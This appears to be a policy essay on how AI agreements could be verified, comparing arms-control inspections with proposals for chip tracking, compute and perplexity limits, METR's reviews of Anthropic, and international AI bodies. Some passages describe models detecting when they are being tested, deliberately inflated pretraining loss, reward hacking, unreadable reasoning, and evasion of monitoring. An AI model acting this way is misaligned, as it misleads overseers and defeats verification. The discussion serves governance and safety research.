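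The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), a successor to UNSCOM, began work in Iraq in November 2002, less than four months before the invasion. To win the Security Council's support for a war, the American government incorrectly presented satellite images of trucks as evidence of mobile weapons laboratories. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of banned weapons and, as Chayes observes, was more accurate than American intelligence.

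The inspectors had not declared Iraq free of weapons. According to Koch and colleagues, the last head of UNSCOM stressed Iraq's violations, the head of UNMOVIC did so to a lesser degree, and the head of the IAEA emphasised compliance. The inspectors were closer to the truth than Washington mainly because they did not treat Iraq's failure to account for some of its old weapons as proof that it still had them.

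The inspectors' access probably explains more of this than their neutrality does. They could visit the suspected sites, and Chayes points out that they had more powers than ordinary IAEA inspectors. In the 1980s the IAEA was just as neutral but had much less access, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. American officers with the same access in 2003 might have reached similar conclusions, though fewer governments would have believed them.

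Chayes also thinks the presence of inspectors until 1998 arguably contributed to Saddam Hussein's decision to get rid of the weapons. Sanctions and the threat of air strikes also pressed him to disarm, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of the inspectors. But Iraq is a useful test in one respect, because it admitted inspectors after losing a war rather than because it already meant to cooperate.

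### When states choose their own inspectors

Most states can choose whether to accept inspectors, which makes it hard to interpret comparisons between inspected and uninspected agreements. Suppose there are 100 agreements, and inspectors have no effect on whether any of them last. Fifty are easy and have an 80% chance of lasting, and fifty are hard and have a 40% chance. If states accept inspectors in 40 of the easy agreements and ten of the hard ones, 72% of the inspected agreements will last, compared with 48% of the others. The 24-point gap would come entirely from states accepting inspectors more often in easy agreements.

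Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the best-known version of this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations. These scholars concluded that most violations result from unclear rules or a lack of capacity, and that talks and technical help work better than penalties.

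Downs and his co-authors compare judging treaties by how well states comply with them to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. A school board member finds that her district's orchestras make as few mistakes as those in a rival district, despite a 75% cut in rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. In the same way, states may comply with treaties because they only sign ones that require little of them.

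The important measure is therefore the depth of cooperation, or how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In a model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement as the cuts deepen. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

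Some arms control treaties fit well with the view that states comply more when a treaty requires less of them. SALT I froze the number of long-range land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any more. The unratified SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more and was violated far more often. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000.

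The INF, CFE and START treaties are harder to explain this way because they required deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues concede that these treaties may be real exceptions, but add that the Soviet system was collapsing and some of the cuts might have happened without the treaties.

Their argument is about punishment, but it also applies to inspection. The American and Russian governments had already decided to give up their chemical stockpiles when the OPCW verified the destruction. The inspectors provided valuable reassurance to everyone else, but this does not show that they caused the disarmament. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies a further gap in the evidence, because states make no agreement that could be studied where effective monitoring would expose too many secrets.

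Selection can also hide the benefit of inspectors. In *Peace Time*, a study of ceasefires, Fortna found that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace is hardest to keep. Strong agreements still reduced the risk of another war. In the example above, suppose states put inspectors in 40 of the hard agreements and ten of the easy ones, and inspectors raise each agreement's chance of lasting by ten percentage points. Then 58% of the inspected agreements would last, against 72% of the others, so inspectors would seem to do harm even though they helped.

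Studies that start from violations also have a selection problem. Koch and colleagues studied four violations and concluded that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce than multilateral ones. Enforcement succeeded in only one of the four cases, when the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the bilateral Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. One success is very weak evidence for a general rule, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably helped. A year after they published, the dispute over the bilateral Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended with the United States leaving the treaty.

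In two cases, inspections stopped for reasons that had little to do with anyone's wish to cheat, which avoids part of the selection problem. INF inspections ended on a date fixed in 1987, and Russia later built a missile that the United States considered a violation, which suggests that inspections may have been deterring cheating. New START inspections stopped because of a pandemic. Both governments said they continued to observe the limits, which suggests that limits can hold for a few years without inspections, although neither government could be as sure of the other's compliance. Under both treaties the inspectors were officials of the other party, so neither case shows whether international inspectors would have made more difference.

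## What an AI inspector would have to check

The IAEA measures nuclear material and the OPCW counts munitions. An AI agreement might limit the size of training runs, require tests before a model's release, or require developers to keep certain safeguards in place. Inspectors would have to check something different for each rule, and some of these things are much harder to check than others.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with enough chips can run.

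| Object | What inspectors could count or measure | Who could do it | Secret at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, serial numbers, location | Manufacturers, customs officers, inspectors on site | Who owns how much compute |
| Data centres | Buildings, power use, installed chips | Satellite operators, power companies, inspectors | Location and capacity, including military sites |
| Training runs | Operations performed, duration, code and data used | Devices in or near the chips, with inspectors to check the devices | Training methods and data |
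| Model weights | A digital fingerprint of each declared file | Inspectors with limited access to the file | The whole product, if someone copies it |
| Test results | Scores on agreed tests | Outside evaluators who can run the model | Dangerous abilities, and the test questions |
| Safety practice | Incidents, share of model activity under monitoring | Reviewers with access to staff and records | Security weaknesses and research plans |

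Chips and data centres are most like what arms inspectors already check, because they are physical and stay in one place for long periods. Inspectors can use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, to confirm that a company released the same model it tested, but not to find out how many other copies exist. Test results and safety practice require the most judgement to assess, and they are also the most relevant to governments that want to know whether a model is dangerous.

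### Lessons from nuclear verification

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether states could check compliance with rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. Baker assumed that mechanisms built into the chips would do much of the checking, an idea other researchers were then developing.

Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, US-Russian arms limits and test bans. Weaker earlier systems had failed, as the IAEA's did in Iraq before 1991. The record of the strongest systems looks encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts at serious violations and would not include undetected ones. Good detection is also of limited use once a state withdraws its cooperation, as Iran did when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

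Baker thought that preparation could reduce the main obstacles to a level that states had accepted for nuclear weapons. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers disclosed their missile bases, so states should be able to disclose their data centres too. By a rough calculation, inspections would have a direct cost no higher than that of nuclear non-proliferation, provided the rules covered only compute-intensive work in data centres. States could set precedents by starting with a limited system, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

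The analogy with arms control is least convincing on secrecy, because a rival who copies a model's weights has the model, while learning where a missile base is doesn't give a rival the missile. To address this, Baker proposed developing ways to check chips without revealing anything else, which still needed a lot of research in 2023.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a broader system, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers describe their declared work truthfully and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

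Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness in July 2025 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has run | Some versions common, but not designs secure enough for rival states | Distrust of suppliers, and old chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Possible to add to existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware | No proven way to show that a cluster ran only the declared work |
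| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Possible to add to existing chips, but sensors and trusted computers for the analysis still needed | Code and data designed to fool the checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Nearly ready | A small, loyal team may not talk |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Nearly ready | Some people lie well |
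| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications, hacked systems | Already in use for other purposes | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The hardware layers would provide the most detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around them until research made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

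Several layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six has an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they have an 88% chance. The three that rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence) would together have a 66% chance. But a government that restricts a project to a few loyal engineers weakens whistleblowing and interviews at once. If neither can expose such a project, only intelligence is left of those three, and their combined chance falls to 30%.

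The sensor layer uses accounting similar to the IAEA's. Inspectors estimate how much work a data centre could have done and subtract what its owner declared. If a site has 20,000 chips and the estimate is accurate to within 5%, the uncertainty is as large as the output of 1,000 chips running all the time. A small percentage error at a large enough site can hide an important quantity, as it can with plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

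Even a perfect system of this kind would only show whether a developer followed the technical rules. Baker and colleagues stress that someone must also establish whether those rules reduce the danger. For example, inspectors might confirm that a company ran the agreed tests on the right model and reported the scores honestly, but the model might behave differently in real use. A November 2026 study, summarised in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the surroundings looked fake.

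### Compute and fissile material

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make. Advanced AI also depends on scarce hardware, since only a few factories can make the best chips. But unlike the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling.

Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a training run to identify the most advanced models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves"). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer operations, including some that had advanced the state of the art. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic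 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs").

A lower threshold makes the inspectors' job harder. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations and 29 days to reach 10²⁵. A developer with about 800 chips could reach 10²⁵ in a year. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters than the "thousands of chips" in the plan by Baker and colleagues, and the favourable cost estimate from 2023 would need revising.

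Better algorithms would keep pushing the threshold down. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup. If training large models improved as much, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would later need about 3 × 10²⁴. But results from a small model may not carry over to large ones, and some of the speedup may come from using the chips better rather than from needing fewer operations.

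Small clusters may also benefit less from new methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many improvements work this way, a hidden cluster would gain less from them than the largest declared clusters.

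Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, according to 凤凰网, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. This is a reason to count all the chips a developer controls instead of relying on the size of one training run.

Chips are therefore more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like the uranium. They are hard to make, countable and reusable, and they can do harmless work as well as dangerous work. The weights are the product, but someone can copy them and leave the original file in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it would if 8 kg of plutonium were taken from a store. AI has no equivalent of fissile material that inspectors can track from production to use.

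### Limits based on perplexity

If compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, inspectors could try to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the developer OpenAI, proposed such a measure in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. For each small unit of text, called a token, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average over N tokens:

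L = −(1/N) Σ log p

A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, which come from the company's own code. With natural logarithms, that means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

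The measure would suit an inspectorate because it is a single number, it does not depend on guessing which dangerous ability to test for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Comparing companies is harder because they use different test data and split text into tokens differently. The loss figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Microsoft made one of its models comparable with OpenAI's by using OpenAI's test data and the same way of splitting text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes its result of 0.819, close to that of an OpenAI model. An inspectorate would need a common test that every company accepted.

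An AI inspector would also have to work quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November, according to 凤凰网. At the recent pace, the company would reach Pachocki's next range in about two and a half to four months, compared with roughly one and a half to two and a half years at the earlier pace. Few treaty bodies could agree on a new limit in four months. But the recent line is fitted to less than a year of data, so the pace could easily change.

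Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but is, on its own, a poor basis for a limit, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

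| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that prohibited losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measure. A company facing a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could adjust the last part of pretraining to keep the loss high without harming the finished product, and customers would not notice because they do not pay for low loss. Keeping the test questions secret, the usual protection against cheating, would not help, because a company can make its model do badly on questions it has not seen. Making a finished model look weak in a broad set of capability tests is harder, because the company must either sell a worse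 product or lie about it.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated checks, four recent models, ordered from weakest to strongest pretraining, had misbehaviour scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 (lower is better). This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, partly because the model with the best score was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned that models with stronger pretraining may do more reasoning that monitors cannot read.

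The two companies disagree, but both would combine loss with other measurements. Pachocki acknowledges that loss misses advances outside pretraining, and proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add capability tests, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The table of OpenAI models is a strong argument against using loss alone. Inspectors would probably need all of these measurements, which would require much more access to a company than loss alone would.

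### What unpublished evidence changes

Outside reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how useful that access is. The company argues in published reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Much of its August *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

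Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the unpublished version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A reader of the public version could have reached the same overall conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much, an error that would matter more as models became more capable.

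This was a fairly light review of one document, and Anthropic had the right to redact it or veto its publication but did neither. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspected state cannot stop the final report from reaching other members.

METR got much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the company had provided test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that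 the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

With this evidence, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also used unpublished material, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

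The public cannot check most of the reasoning in the study of research speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason for the redactions, since faster progress could increase the danger under review.

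The redactions matter because the evidence has more than one plausible explanation. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, suggests instead that Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that an earlier acceleration across the industry coincided with heavier reinforcement learning and more compute for running models. The redacted material might show which explanation is right, but outsiders have to rely on METR's description of it. Governments that received a redacted report from an international AI body would have the same problem, and might have to decide on sanctions.

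Some promises would be easier to check than others. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can confirm either the original date or the delay. An inspector with reliable records from the chips could at least confirm when the run started. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Checking that would require judging the purpose of the research, which chips can't record.

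### Differences of kind and of degree

Andersson Sundén and colleagues list three weaknesses in the comparison with arms control: dual use, speed of change and pay. Private ownership is another common objection.

Private ownership makes AI inspections different only in degree from inspections that already take place. OPCW inspectors visit private chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. AI companies have more to lose from a single leak, because the weights contain most of what a competitor would want, but some of the ways to protect secrets during an inspection are already known.

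Dual use poses a partly different problem for AI than for chemicals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues overstate the difference when they contrast sarin, which they say has no civilian use, with chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The chemical weapons ban also covers ordinary industrial chemicals, which it allows or prohibits depending on their purpose. For AI, however, an owner's good intentions are not enough, because a company that only wants to sell a useful assistant may still produce a model that helps attackers or escapes its control. An inspector would therefore have to predict what a model might do, which chemical inspectors do not have to do for a chemical such as phosgene.

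AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while inspection rules from 1997 still largely work for chemical weapons. OPCW members took more than a year and a half after the Salisbury attack to add Novichok agents to their lists. An AI limit could be out of date by then, so its numbers would have to be easier to change than the treaty itself. Tests also go out of date, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

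The ease of copying model weights is a clearer difference in kind than any on their list. Inspectors can check where a declared copy is and who has access to it, but no number of inspectors can prove that no other copy exists.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. A hundred inspectors would cost $10 million a year at $100,000 each, $50 million at $500,000 each, and $300 million at $3 million each, which is several times the OPCW's whole budget.

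An AI inspectorate would not need a hundred senior engineers, because counting chips and checking records takes more ordinary technical skills. Twenty at $1 million each would cost $20 million, which a group of rich countries could afford. Keeping them independent would be harder, since many would expect to return to the few companies they had inspected. A term limit like the OPCW's would make such returns more likely.

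## Proposals for an international AI body and who would inspect

Plans for an international AI body differ most in whom the inspectors would work for. In some plans they would work for a new organisation, and in others for the United States and China. In other plans, national regulators would oversee companies and an international body would check the regulators.

Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons in five arrangements for technology with both civilian and military uses: the IAEA, the OPCW, the START treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls. They conclude that an AI agreement would probably need verification, extra influence for the leading AI powers, rules that can change quickly, and benefits for states that join. One way to share influence is the IAEA's, which gives 13 of the 35 seats on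 its Board to states with advanced nuclear technology and has the members elect the other 22.

Some of these aims conflict. Leading powers often get extra influence through a veto, which makes the rules harder to change. The Wassenaar Arrangement updates its control lists by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates. An AI agreement with the same rule could soon be out of date.

### A new organisation with its own inspectors

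Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation and do not think the IAEA should take on AI. They would model its institutions on the OPCW's, especially the way the OPCW involves industry, and its technical work on the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban. The AI network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member asked.

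Their most original idea is that unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any government having to accuse another. This addresses the reluctance to accuse that has left the OPCW's challenge inspections unused, but much depends on the threshold the organisation sets.

Suppose the network monitors 5,000 large electricity users, one of which hides a data centre, and wrongly flags 2% of the others each year. Inspectors would make about 100 fruitless visits a year to find one hidden site, if they found it at all. That is half the number of industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025, so a well-funded organisation could afford it. Frequent false alarms might help, because a visit would no longer seem like an insult. But a government that knew the trigger level could keep a hidden site just below it.

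Other proposals would let an agency set limits as well as check them. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories found an agency similar to the IAEA. Operators of large computing facilities would report their compute use to it, and later the hardware would report directly. The agency and the signatories would agree on limits, which would have legal force in those countries, and the agency could lower them as algorithms improved. This goes well beyond what states have delegated to the IAEA, which cannot change the obligations in the NPT.

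*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a moratorium on dangerous AI development that draws on principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. More recently, Robinson proposed that the United Nations convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Under this proposal, the United States and China would start talks immediately, and an initial agency would exist by 2028.

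### A treaty run by the United States and China

The most detailed draft gives its organisation much less independence. It is a 15-article treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

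The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some models already exceeded in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side can refuse. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility.

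A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers of chips, set inspection standards and coordinate the work. Its head could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is a good way to avoid the slowness of most treaty bodies. However, the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would also run their own verification.

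The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Scher and colleagues compare it to the IAEA's Board, but that Board can act over its members' objections. In September 2026 it reported Iran to the Security Council even though Russia and China voted against doing so. The Executive Council could not act against the United States or China without that country's consent.

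This matters most for challenge inspections, which Scher and colleagues say they modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, although their voting rule is nearly the opposite of the convention's.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Needs the consent of every Council member |
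| Vote for the accused state | None | Yes, if it is on the Council |
| Entry to the site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| Inspectors | OPCW staff | People whom both the accuser and the accused have approved |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |

Under the draft, a challenge inspection in China or the United States would need that country's consent, so the procedure would be useful mainly for inspecting other countries. To monitor each other, the two powers would have to rely on their own intelligence and on the inspectors already stationed at each other's declared sites.

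The draft is also unusual in what it allows after a violation. The Council could demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes also show a risk of using force, because the IAEA has not seen Iran's enriched uranium since then.

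*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with limits on AI research, which Scher and colleagues also want, but it assumes a different employer for the inspectors, a verification authority. If that authority were an international organisation, they would be international inspectors in the usual sense.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint US-Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. These are rough guesses, but they explain why the draft gives the two countries control and still tries to cover all the others.

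### Auditing regulators instead of companies

An international body could also leave the inspection of companies to national governments and check how well they do it. Trager, Harack and colleagues called this a "jurisdictional certification approach" in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023). Wasil and colleagues list it among proposals in which an international institution would certify national regulators.

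Proposals for an international AI body usually cite the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a precedent. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) says that ICAO and similar bodies for shipping and financial crime monitor whether countries adopt good regulations, and in some cases whether they enforce them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also points to aviation and shipping, where international bodies combine common standards with accident investigations and audits, but concludes that existing institutions cannot simply be copied for AI.

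For AI, auditors might ask whether a national regulator has the legal power to enter a data centre, enough qualified staff, and records of what it did after a failed safety test. They would not need to see a model's weights. Auditing regulators would protect trade secrets much better than sending foreign inspectors into companies, and a small staff could cover many countries.

The approach is better at finding carelessness than deception. Governments generally want their airlines to be safe, so an auditor who finds a gap is helping them. A government with a secret AI programme would hide it from the regulator and keep it out of the files that auditors read. Penalties would also affect countries unevenly. Limiting access to powerful AI in countries with inadequate rules, one possible penalty, would put pressure on countries that import the technology but very little on the United States or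 China.

### Starting with national testing

Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments first concentrate on overseeing AI companies while preparing for an international inspectorate in the long term. According to Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation already provide some oversight by testing advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major developers.

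The British tests are a small step towards international inspection, because a British agency examines products that are mostly American. No treaty obliges companies to take part, so they can decline, and neither institute has a right to search for undisclosed models. Other governments also have to trust the results, and China is unlikely to accept an American agency's assurance that an American model is safe.

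Accascina asks why only two countries should have this assurance and proposes a small UN evaluation unit, built from existing UN resources such as its International Computing Centre. Developers would extend their existing agreements with the British and American governments to this unit. This proposal is the closest to a delegated inspectorate. The unit could start without a treaty, but it would depend on the goodwill of the companies it tested and probably of the American government.

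The US government can already decide who has access to an AI model. In 2026 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release its most capable model to roughly 100 American institutions, two weeks after an export-control order took it offline for everyone. But US oversight remains mostly voluntary. In September several technology executives signed an agreement with President Trump that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

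Starting with national inspectors is sensible because an international inspectorate would need tested methods and trained people, and few organisations outside the AI companies have either. But the temporary arrangement risks becoming permanent. Accascina expects governments to keep extending whatever they set up first. This concern deserves to be taken seriously because the Vienna Document has kept its national inspectors for more than three decades.

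### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China made a bilateral AI treaty, arms control precedent would strongly favour having each country inspect the other, because they are rivals with capable intelligence services and each could pay for its own inspectors. But unlike Washington and Moscow, they have no history of inspecting each other's weapons sites, and their current talks have much more modest aims.

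In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Beijing confirmed both steps but used the term "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and the Greek outlet InfoCom noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

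Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for AI to remain under human control. None of these steps gives either country a right to inspect the other.

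Even a warning channel needs some of the groundwork for inspections. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. They would probably need technical staff for this. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow.

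### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The United Nations has so far built institutions for studying and discussing AI. In 2024 an advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a fund, an exchange for technical standards and a small UN office, among other things. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* does not list an inspectorate among the recommendations.

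The scientific panel now exists and published its first assessment in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and its founders partly modelled it on the UN's climate panel, according to TRT World's *UN steps in to help governments regulate AI*.

Secretary-General Guterres expressed support for an AI body similar to the IAEA in 2023, and on 23 November 2026 he called for a framework with independent oversight. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight. Independent oversight could mean anything from a committee of experts to a full inspectorate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue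 the idea.

Two weeks before that speech, France announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clearer responsibility for developers, and better sharing of information and early warnings.

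The companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, agreed to allow some independent testing. BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that Britain and Japan joined the talks without signing, and that Bessent also took part. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

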